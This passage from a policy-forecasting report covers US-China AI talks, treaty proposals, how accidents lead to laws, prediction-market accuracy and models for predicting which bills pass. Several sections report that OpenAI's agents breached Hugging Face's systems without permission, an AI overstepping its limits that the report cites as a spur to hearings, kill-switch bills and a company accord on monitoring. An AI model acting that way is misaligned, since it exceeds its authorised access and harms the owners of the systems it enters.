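The United States and China went further in Washington that September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November" and the Chinese government said "in November", so an October meeting would have matched only the White House's account.

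It was even unclear whether the dialogue had started. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from a Taiwanese news site, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first session in September, and that the two governments set the next one for 27 November. But 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that on 8 October a journalist asked China's foreign ministry when the *first* meeting would be, and the spokesperson told the journalist to ask the responsible department. Anyone resolving a question about the November session should look for an official account of what happened there, since a scheduled date doesn't show that the session took place.

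Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement shouldn't count as adoption, since neither government has published a text it could be held to. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

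The incident channel depends more on domestic law than the announcements suggest. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first need systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to share, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). A US federal incident reporting law would therefore make the channel more likely to be useful. Without one, American officials could still pass on what companies chose to tell them, but China would have less reason to trust that it was hearing everything.

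### A treaty to limit training

Several groups want much more than a channel. Miotti proposes a worldwide ceiling on training. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk from superintelligence, drafted another proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that bans training above 10²⁴ operations, monitors smaller runs and tracks the specialised chips that large runs need. Sobel's bill in Britain and the Sanders–Casar ban in the United States also call for international action.

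In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and many organisations supported the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which was less specific but asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Six weeks before that deadline, at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was still calling the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". Trump told the same meeting that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

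Even specialists who favour talks don't expect a treaty soon. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead, though that confidence also gives him less reason to accept a limit. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, adds that China also has little reason to freeze the race, because it is close enough to believe it can catch up.

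A binding US–China limit on training by the end of 2028 probably has about a 1% chance. Trump, who remains president until January 2029, would have to reverse his position, and the two governments would then have at most about two years to finish the deal. Three of the four agreements in the table took longer than that. The odds improve under the next president, but only if the two countries have worked out how to inspect a data centre by then. An incident channel that officials actually use by the end of 2028 seems much more likely, with a chance near 50%, because both governments have already promised it in writing and neither would have to give up a model.

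## Do accidents and public alarm lead to binding rules?

Accidents sometimes lead to binding rules, but usually only if a suitable proposal already exists and the people who could block it let it through. The political scientist John Kingdon developed this account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy.

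Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently. In the first, officials come to see a condition as a problem, often because of a crisis. In the second, specialists write and revise proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power wants them. The third is politics, which includes elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy window opens when all three come together, and it can close within months as attention moves elsewhere.

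The theory is easier to apply to the past than to the future, because once the outcome of a bill is known, one can always say that the politics were favourable or unfavourable to match. A forecaster therefore has to decide in advance what would count as favourable politics, such as 60 senators on record in support or a president's promise to sign.

### Which accidents get attention

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies how accidents change the policy agenda. Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to the public and officials at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, partly by looking at who testified to Congress afterwards and what they discussed.

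Organised experts made a large difference. Earthquake scientists and engineers used each disaster to argue for research and better buildings. No comparable group did this after hurricanes, so Congress talked mostly about relief for victims. After nuclear accidents, organised groups argued on both sides. When Three Mile Island partially melted down in 1979, critics saw a narrow escape from catastrophe, while the industry could say the plant had contained most of the radiation.

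The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 fits Birkland's definition, although it injured nobody. Experts were also ready to explain it. Senator Josh Hawley based part of his case against OpenAI on an investigation by two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research. But as with Three Mile Island, people can draw opposite lessons from the breach. Some see AI escaping human control, while others see a testing failure that companies can fix themselves.

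### Four disasters and what Congress did

| Event | Earlier proposals | What Congress did | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that killed over 100 people in autumn 1937 | Drug safety bill introduced in 1933 | Required makers to show that new drugs were safe (June 1938) | About 8 months |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, March 1989 | Oil spill liability bills since the 1970s | Passed the Oil Pollution Act (August 1990) | 17 months |
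| Equifax data breach, disclosed in September 2017, affecting about 147 million people | Data security bills since the 2000s | Made credit freezes free (May 2018), with no general data security duty | 8 months for the freezes |
| Sandy Hook school shooting, which killed 26 people at the school in December 2012 | Bills on background checks at gun shows since 1999 | Senate blocked wider background checks (April 2013) | No law |

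Proposals already existed before all four events, so a ready proposal isn't enough to produce binding rules. The oil spill parallels AI because one of the main obstacles to a federal liability law had been disagreement over whether it should override stricter state rules. After the spill, Congress passed the law and left the state rules in place.

The Equifax breach is probably the closest match to the Hugging Face breach, since both involved computer security at a technology-dependent company and killed no one. Congress responded to Equifax by adopting a cheap remedy but not the expensive one, and it did so in a banking law that mostly loosened regulation.

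Even the conclusion that Sandy Hook led to no federal gun law depends on the deadline. In June 2022, a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed a gun law narrower than the 2013 proposal. Sandy Hook may have contributed to that law, but nobody can say how much.

People tend to remember the disasters that led to famous laws, so they overestimate how often disasters lead to laws. Suppose 8 of 40 serious accidents led to a binding law within two years, or 20%. Someone who remembers all 8 of those accidents but only 4 of the other 32 will put the rate at 8 in 12, or 67%. Forecasters can avoid this error by listing the accidents first, using some measure of severity, and only then looking up what legislators did.

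A forecaster also needs to know how often such laws pass without an accident. If the rate in an ordinary two-year period were 5%, an accident in this example would have made a law roughly four times as likely, but most accidents would still not have led to one.

### From the breach to the White House accord

The American response in 2026 went as follows:

- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face.
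- **23 July:** Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, presented as a response to the breach. The FRONTIER Act followed the same day. In the Senate, Ted Cruz postponed a markup planned for July.
- **4 August:** The White House met leading AI companies to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy.
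- **8 September:** Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was resigning because AI companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. Two days later Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, as AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.
- **12 September:** Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*
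- **14 September:** President Trump rejected the idea, asking when industry leaders had ever sought regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".
- **16 September:** Senator John Kennedy planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring a company-controlled kill switch by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the election.
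- **29 September:** Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House accord.
- **30 September:** Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". Altman declined to appear, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.
- **3 November:** Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

By early December, this had not led to any federal law placing binding safety duties on frontier developers. In mid-November, Cruz, whose Senate negotiations had stalled, postponed a classified briefing on the breach and possible new powers, according to Brugger's *Classified briefing set to include embattled Commerce official is postponed*.

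On the day of the accord, Trump signed a binding order, but it concerned terminology. It told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage and to propose a definition. A lawsuit could still bind one company without a new statute. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked a California court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

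In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a recognised problem and several proposals, but lacked favourable politics. The House also had only one week left in September to act before it broke for the election.

### What the breach changed

Much of the legislation that followed the breach was already under way, so the breach does not account for all of it. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, Trump's order on advanced AI and the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act all appeared in the same week in early June. The Senate negotiators were revising a bill that John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had introduced in November 2023.

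The breach's effect on the Kill Switch Act is harder to judge. Two days is very little time to write a bill and recruit a cosponsor from the other party, so Lieu's office may well have started earlier and timed the bill to follow the breach. Sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act, announced on 9 September, cited the breach. Hawley's investigation and hearing were about the breach, so they wouldn't have happened without it.

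The breach also seems to have changed some positions. OpenAI asked for a stricter SB 53 a month later. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues describe as partly a rapid-response group for AI failures. Its founders may also have been responding to Coxon, Amodei or the election.

A researcher could separate these influences by comparing each bill's text before and after 21 July. New provisions on loss of control or unauthorised access would be some evidence that the breach mattered. If the text barely changed, the breach may have affected only the bill's publicity and timing, though timing can decide whether a bill passes.

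### What the companies promised

The one-page accord has four layers of controls. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the process. The first layer includes preventing models from hacking other systems, which was the failure at issue in July.

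Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos among those who attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could comply after very different checks.

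Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound. But the accord leaves room for a law. Its text, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

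Binding duties have followed voluntary promises before. Seven AI companies made safety commitments to President Biden in July 2023, and eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Biden's order requiring safety test reports followed at the end of October. That precedent is a weak guide to 2027, because Biden wanted binding duties, whereas Trump has said existing law is enough.

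### Support and salience

Polls that cover only support, meaning the share of people who favour a measure, are poor predictors of whether governments will adopt it. They leave out salience, which is how much people care about the issue compared with other issues.

People can agree with a pollster without giving anything up, and pollsters rarely mention what a measure would cost or which other bills it would delay. People who share an aim may also disagree about the law. Americans who want AI to be safer, for example, can still disagree about whether federal rules should replace state ones.

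Public support also varies too little between proposals to help a forecaster. If 70% of the public favours nearly every AI rule pollsters ask about, that figure doesn't show which rule will pass. And legislators respond to the people who might vote against them, who can be a small minority. After the Sandy Hook shooting, about nine in ten Americans favoured background checks for all gun buyers, but the proposal to extend them won 54 votes in the Senate and needed 60.

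Near-unanimous support among politicians doesn't always produce a law. The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate 91 to 3 in the last Congress but did not become law. In 2026 it was back in committee, which approved it by voice vote along with bills on children's chatbots and AI toys (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Public opinion still matters on average. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared it with state law on 39 policies in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012). States were more likely to have a policy when more of their residents wanted it, but state law matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. The match was better on salient issues. A forecaster should therefore pay more attention to whether voters raise AI unprompted than to how many support a proposed rule when polled.

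### What voters said in November

The most quoted evidence that AI has become salient is the NBC exit poll, in which 56% of voters called the issue either "crucial" to their vote for Congress (23%) or a "major" factor (33%).

News reports differ on what "the issue" was. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, apply the percentages to data centres, while Crowell & Moring say voters were asked about AI and data centres together. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers" and draws on the network's own exit poll. None of these is the same as catastrophic risk.

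A voter can call many issues major, so the figure also doesn't mean that AI decided 56% of votes. CBS News (2026) found that AI data centres were not the most crucial issue and treated the election mainly as a verdict on Trump and the economy.

Opposition to data centres was clearer. In the NBC poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new one in their community. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local measures went against data centres, and that those 40 set new limits or requirements. Other counts are higher, partly because some include measures from earlier in the year. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports Ballotpedia's total of 46 out of 47.

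The measures' terms were narrower than the headlines about bans suggest:

- In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, the measure prohibited data centres "with an electrical demand or peak load exceeding 25 megawatts", as a local campaigner describes it in Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*.
- Some towns in Maine banned construction for 180 days.
- One Kansas measure banned for ten years any data centre that used more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).
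- Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception. Its voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects, including 100-megawatt data centres (Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*).

None of these measures regulates what a model can do. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) describes an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views on local data centres. 28% gave environmental reasons, while only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. CBS did find that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good also opposed local data centres. But a politician could satisfy many voters who oppose data centres by protecting their water and electricity bills.

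Support turned into law so quickly in these towns because residents could often put measures on the ballot themselves. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The Upper Sandusky campaign qualified with 229 valid signatures, 17 more than it needed, and then had to win one public vote that no committee chair or president could block. The United States has no national ballot initiative, so a federal AI safety bill with the same level of support would still have to pass Congress.

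### Has alarm delayed a law or replaced one?

Five months without a federal law is too short to conclude that public alarm won't lead to one. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill, and the same delay from July 2026 would end in December 2027. On this view, the breach and the September warnings raised the odds of a law, but it could pass only in a new Congress. The new caucus and OpenAI's call for mandatory rules both fit this view.

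Public alarm may instead be leading to voluntary commitments rather than binding rules. KIOS reported that in September Speaker Mike Johnson told the leading AI companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, dismissed the Senate investigation as a mild concession to public anger in *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

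In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett use a model to argue that companies can prevent a law by voluntarily doing part of what it would require. Suppose campaigners value an audit law at 10 and fighting for it would cost them 5. If companies voluntarily provide 6 of the 10, the law would add only 4, which is less than the cost of fighting for it. They also found that companies cut toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members, as one would expect if companies were trying to avoid regulation.

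The accord is more likely to reduce demand for an audit law than for a law requiring companies to report serious incidents to the government. It promises outside audits, so opponents of an audit law can say that companies already have them. None of its four layers requires incident reports to the government, so members of Congress have less of an excuse to vote against a reporting law.

Hearings in 2027 will be weak evidence, because Democratic chairs will hold them in either case. Republican support in the Senate would be better evidence, especially if four or more Republicans sponsor a binding frontier safety bill. Suppose a forecaster gives this a 50% chance of happening by June if alarm has only been delayed, and a 15% chance if the accord is absorbing it. Starting from even odds, the forecaster should raise the probability of the delay explanation to 77% if the sponsors appear by then,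 and lower it to 37% if they don't.

The accord will look more like a first draft of a law if the companies that signed it publish their auditors' findings and support a bill that makes the same four steps compulsory, and like a substitute for a law if they cite it as a reason to vote against such a bill. To see whether public concern lasts without fresh news, pollsters should ask people to name the country's most important problem without offering AI as an option, preferably during a few quiet months.

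Another serious breach would spoil this test. If Congress then passed a law, it would be hard to tell whether the law was a delayed response to the alarm of 2026 or mainly a response to the new breach.

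## How accurate have forecasters and prediction markets been?

Forecasters have a short record on AI policy, and much of it comes from easy questions, such as whether Congress would pass a binding AI law in 2025. They correctly predicted that it wouldn't. Two state frontier safety bills were harder to predict because it was unclear whether the governors would sign them. Forecasters correctly leaned toward a veto of California's SB 1047, but some were still leaning against New York's RAISE Act becoming law only days before it did.

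Most of these forecasts come from six websites. On Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts for real money. A contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 9 cents implies a chance of about 9%. Manifold works similarly but mostly with play money. On Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, people submit probabilities without betting, and each site combines them.

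### Tetlock's experts and superforecasters

The best-known evidence on political forecasting comes from psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He spent nearly two decades collecting probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. As a group, they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming recent trends would continue. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory, and famous experts were, if anything, less accurate than the rest.

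Tetlock then helped run the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. *Superforecasting* (2015), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, reports that prediction markets beat teams of ordinary volunteers by about 20%. Teams of "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of forecasters, beat those markets by 15 to 30%. Superforecasters tended to start from a base rate, split a question into parts and revise their forecasts often, usually by small amounts.

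People can forecast politics with skill, but the tournament had nearly 500 questions, most of which closed within a year. AI policy has produced far fewer questions with known answers. Someone who did well in the tournament may still not know how a governor handles AI bills, though a good tournament record is probably a better credential than a career in AI research.

### A federal AI law in 2025

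In *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a law with binding AI rules, such as a safety standard or a ban on some use, would pass before 2026. Research funding, study committees and executive orders did not count. The crowd's final forecast was a 1% chance, and no such law passed.

A similar contract on Kalshi cost 25 cents at one point in 2025, according to Kalshi's *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?*. Quiver Quantitative, a financial data site, reported that the price was 6 cents by 1 December, and Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* showed it at 1 cent on 17 December.

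A correct "no" on a question like this shows little skill, because the base rate alone would have given the same answer. Selling at the 25-cent price is better evidence of skill, because the trader either knew something that other traders didn't or had at least looked up the base rate.

### Would Newsom veto SB 1047?

SB 1047 was a better test. *SB 1047 Our Side Of The Story*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post based on supporters' accounts, reports that the legislature passed the bill by 49 to 15 and 29 to 9, and that Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on. Governor Newsom had until 30 September 2024 to decide. On 20 September, the chance of a veto was 77% on Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* and 75% on a second Manifold market. Newsom vetoed the bill nine days later.

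Forecasters had argued about this in an online discussion called *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*. The person who started it pointed out that Newsom vetoed only about 15% of bills. Others thought that SB 1047 was too unusual for that rate to apply, and gave three main reasons:

- Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, had denounced the bill. One participant believed she had never before opposed a state bill by a California Democrat.
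- Newsom was thought to want the presidency, so he had more reason than state legislators to please national party leaders and technology companies.
- Seven Democrats had voted against the bill and others had not voted, which one participant took to be a polite way of voting no.

One participant put the chance of a veto at 80% and another at 60%. Moving from a base rate of 15% to 75% means multiplying the odds of a veto by 17, from 0.15/0.85 to 0.75/0.25. To justify that, evidence like Pelosi's statement and a few missing votes would have to appear 17 times as often before a veto as before a signature, which seems unlikely.

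The veto is consistent with all three reasons, so we can't tell from it which of them mattered. Before the veto, Newsom had publicly worried about the bill's "chilling effect", as thezvi recalls in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. The discussion left this out, but it may have been the best cue, because what a governor says about a particular bill is more direct evidence than guesses about his ambitions. The legislature's lopsided votes and the poll both wrongly suggested that he would sign.

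People don't always bet according to what they believe. The participant who gave 60% had bet on a veto largely as "an emotional hedge", so that some winnings would offset the bad news if it came.

Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) shows a 1% chance of enactment from 118 forecasters. That is much closer to the outcome than Manifold's 26%, but it is the last forecast, from the very end of the period. Over the question's whole life, the crowd earned a baseline score of 19.9, on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The formula is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, so a constant forecast would have needed a p of 0.57 to earn that score. The crowd therefore did about as well as someone who always gave the bill a 43% chance.

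### The RAISE Act and its rewrite

On 16 December 2025, Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* gave the bill a 43% chance of becoming law by the new year. Governor Hochul signed it within days. The other 57% was on the bill having passed the legislature without becoming law, which covered both a veto and the possibility that Hochul would still be deciding on 1 January.

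Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) had a later deadline of 7 February. Its crowd forecast jumped from about 31% to 59% in a single day. The crowd's accuracy score would therefore differ greatly depending on whether it was based on the forecast before or after the jump.

Manifold's market on the RAISE Act stayed open for three weeks after Governor Hochul signed the bill. The market's organiser had said that a near-verbatim copy of California's SB 53 would not count as the RAISE Act, and the final text wasn't available until January. The organiser sold their own stake, then gave two AI models the original bill, the final bill and the market's rules. Both models answered that the RAISE Act had become law, and the market closed on 9 January. The last price was 90%, so traders still saw some risk of a "no".

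### Scoring the forecasts

The table also includes two June 2025 prices shown beside Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* One was for a New York AI safety bill in 2025. It makes sense only as a question about whether a bill would become law, since New York already had a bill.

| Question | Platform and date | Chance given | What happened | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
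| SB 1047 becomes law | Manifold, 20 September 2024 | 26% | Newsom vetoed it | 0.07 |
| SB 1047 becomes law | Metaculus, final | 1% | Newsom vetoed it | 0.0001 |
| New York AI safety law in 2025 | Manifold, June 2025 | 24% | Hochul signed the RAISE Act | 0.58 |
| US or California requires training licences before 2026 | Manifold, June 2025 | 21% | Neither did | 0.04 |
| Federal AI law before 2026 | Kalshi, 1 December 2025 | 6% | No law | 0.004 |
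| Federal AI law before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative, final | 1% | No law | 0.0001 |
| RAISE Act is law by 1 January 2026 | Manifold, 16 December 2025 | 43% | Hochul signed it | 0.32 |

A fair comparison uses forecasts made about equally long before the outcome. Two of the contested forecasts come from the last ten days before a governor acted. Manifold gave SB 1047 a 26% chance of being signed and the RAISE Act a 43% chance. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for guessing 50% both times. Giving each bill an 85% chance, on the assumption that governors sign 85% of bills, would have averaged 0.37, doing well on the RAISE Act, which was signed, and very badly on SB 1047, which was vetoed. Traders beat both simple methods, but with two cases this could easily be luck.

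Adding easy questions would make the same traders look much more accurate. If they had also given a 1% chance to each of eight federal bills that failed, their average score would have improved from 0.20 to 0.04, though they would be no better at judging uncertain cases.

Platforms' advertised accuracy figures are also inflated by races whose winner is already obvious. A Polymarket spokesperson claimed that its election markets were 98% accurate one day before the vote, according to KSL's *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets*, but by then many races are no longer in doubt. The watchdog group Campaign for Accountability checked Kalshi's odds on the day before 645 primaries in 2026. In competitive races, underdogs won roughly 30% more often than the prices implied, as HR News' *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) reports. At that rate, a candidate priced at 20% would have had about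 a 26% chance of winning. This is a single analysis by an advocacy organisation, but the finding covers competitive races, where forecasts are useful.

### What the prices for 2026 referred to

On 3 June 2026, a Polymarket contract implied a 9% chance of a federal AI safety law by the end of the year, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*. Kalshi's contract stood at 17% the same day, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*. On 26 July, the forecast from 820 people on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* was 21%. By early December, there was no binding federal safety law and Congress was about to adjourn, so a sensible forecast for such a law in 2026 would have been well below all three.

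Part of the gap comes from the rules. Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION* sets out its contract terms, and Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* repeats the Metaculus criteria.

| Measure | Polymarket | Kalshi | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law limiting how developers train models | Counts | Counts | Counts if meant to prevent harm |
| Law requiring only incident reports | Not listed | Not listed | Counts |
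| Law requiring human oversight of AI systems | Counts | Not listed | Counts if meant to prevent harm |
| Law restricting sales of American chatbots abroad | Not listed | Counts | Depends on its purpose |
| Executive order imposing a safety duty on developers | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |

Polymarket's 9% did not measure the chance of a federal audit or reporting law. The FRONTIER Act's main duties aren't on either exchange's list of qualifying measures, although its power to suspend a model's release might qualify. A law that stopped Americans from using a Chinese chatbot, however, could trigger a payout on Kalshi even if it did nothing about catastrophic risk.

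Metaculus' question is broader because it includes executive orders. Yet it was still open in late July, six weeks after the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Forecasters presumably didn't regard a directive to one company as a statute or executive order. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict that the government would restrict a frontier model in 2026 and still lose on this question.

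If the two exchanges had used identical rules, a trader could have bought "yes" on Polymarket for 9 cents and "no" on Kalshi for 83 cents, paying 92 cents in total to receive $1 whatever Congress did. Such trades could have closed the price gap. Under the actual rules, however, both bets would lose if Congress passed only a limit on chatbot exports.

The prices were also based on little money. By 3 June, Kalshi's contract had attracted about $7,100 in total and Polymarket's about $99,000. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* put Polymarket at 30% on 18 May, and the price fell 21 points over the next two weeks or so. On one day, Orrery reported a trading volume of $151.51 and a seven-point fall, which may reflect one person's opinion.

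Prices for unlikely outcomes can also stay too high because traders earn little by correcting them. Suppose a trader thinks the true chance is 5% and buys "no" at 91 cents in June. The expected profit is 4 cents, or 4.4% over seven months, on money that could have earned perhaps 2% in a savings account. Many traders wouldn't bother, particularly if the exchange pays no interest on their stake. A forecaster should therefore be wary of taking a price of 9% rather than 5% as a sign that Congress is more likely to act.

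Someone also has to decide whether an unclear law counts. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that Kalshi's staff make this decision, while Polymarket leaves it to a vote among owners of a cryptocurrency. Those who vote for the losing side lose some of their holdings, so voters have a reason to choose the answer they expect others to choose, which is usually but not always the right one.

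### What experts favour and what they expect

Surveys of AI experts are a poor substitute for these forecasts because they mostly don't ask what governments will do. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts what leading AI companies should do, and 98% agreed that the companies should have outside auditors examine their models. That shows that these experts favour audits, but not whether Congress will require them.

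In a 2025 study of AI and biological weapons by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%. The experts were forecasting what these safeguards would achieve, not whether governments would adopt them. To test forecasts of adoption, the institute would also have to ask them how likely governments are to require the screening, by what date and under which law, and then compare their answers with what happened.

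## Can computer models predict which measures pass?

Computer models can separate bills that are likely to pass from hopeless ones fairly well when trained on thousands of past bills. There are far fewer AI safety bills, and nobody has yet shown that a model can predict which of them will pass. Researchers have tried statistical models that look for patterns in past bills, bargaining models that calculate a compromise from what each politician wants, and language models that generate forecasts from text about a proposal.

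### Learning from past bills

*Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) predicted whether each of 68,863 bills introduced in Congress between 2001 and 2015 would become law. About 4% of them did.

Some inputs describe a bill's context, such as its subject, the number of cosponsors, the sponsor's years in Congress, whether the sponsor's party has a majority, and whether the sponsor sits on the committee that will handle the bill. The other input is the bill's text. Nay trained one simple language model on bills that became law and another on bills that failed. A sentence that looks more like the successful bills than the failed ones raises the new bill's probability of becoming law, and the overall model averages over all the sentences.

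Nay trained the model only on earlier Congresses, as a real forecaster would have to, and used it to predict the outcome of every bill in the next one. Nay then added that Congress to the training data and repeated the process, covering seven Congresses in all. The test was run twice, once with each bill's earliest text and once with its latest.

| Information used | AUC, earliest version | Brier score, earliest version | AUC, latest version | Brier score, latest version |
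|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for the chamber | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0.58 | 0.035 |
| Text only | 0.76 | 0.035 | 0.93 | 0.027 |
| Context only | 0.83 | 0.031 | 0.87 | 0.028 |
| Text and context | 0.85 | 0.029 | 0.96 | 0.021 |

AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen successful bill above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing scores 0.5. For new bills, adding the text to the sponsor and committee data improves the AUC only from 0.83 to 0.85. A model using only the text gets the same Brier score as the base rate. A model using the text with the sponsor and committee data gets a Brier score about 17% better than the base rate's, a modest gain.

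The scores for the latest version look much better, but they partly reflect what has already happened to the bill. Most bills stall before getting a second version, so a revised text is itself a sign of progress. H.R. 3590 began as a short bill on housing tax changes for service members and had become the 906-page Affordable Care Act shortly before it was enacted. The model gave it a 23% chance based on the first version and 60% based on the last. A forecaster can fairly use new versions as they appear, but shouldn't expect an AUC of 0.96 on the day a bill is introduced.

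A model like this could also mislead in 2027. Bills sponsored by members of the majority party do much better in Nay's data, so Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would score higher when Democrats take over the House. But Nay's inputs don't include the president's party, so the model couldn't directly account for a Democratic Congress sending its bills to a Republican president.

### Calculating a compromise

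The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita built models to forecast political decisions. A researcher, usually with help from specialists, lists everyone who can influence a decision and gives each of them three numbers: their position on a scale of possible outcomes, their power, and how much the issue matters to them. The model then calculates who could credibly threaten whom, and who would give way.

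A simpler model takes the same three numbers and calculates a weighted mean:

predicted outcome = sum of (power × salience × position) ÷ sum of (power × salience)

Here is an invented negotiation over an audit law, where 0 means no duty and 100 means frequent audits by a regulator that can block a model's release:

| Participant | Position | Power | Salience | Power × salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
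| President | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Senate Republicans | 30 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
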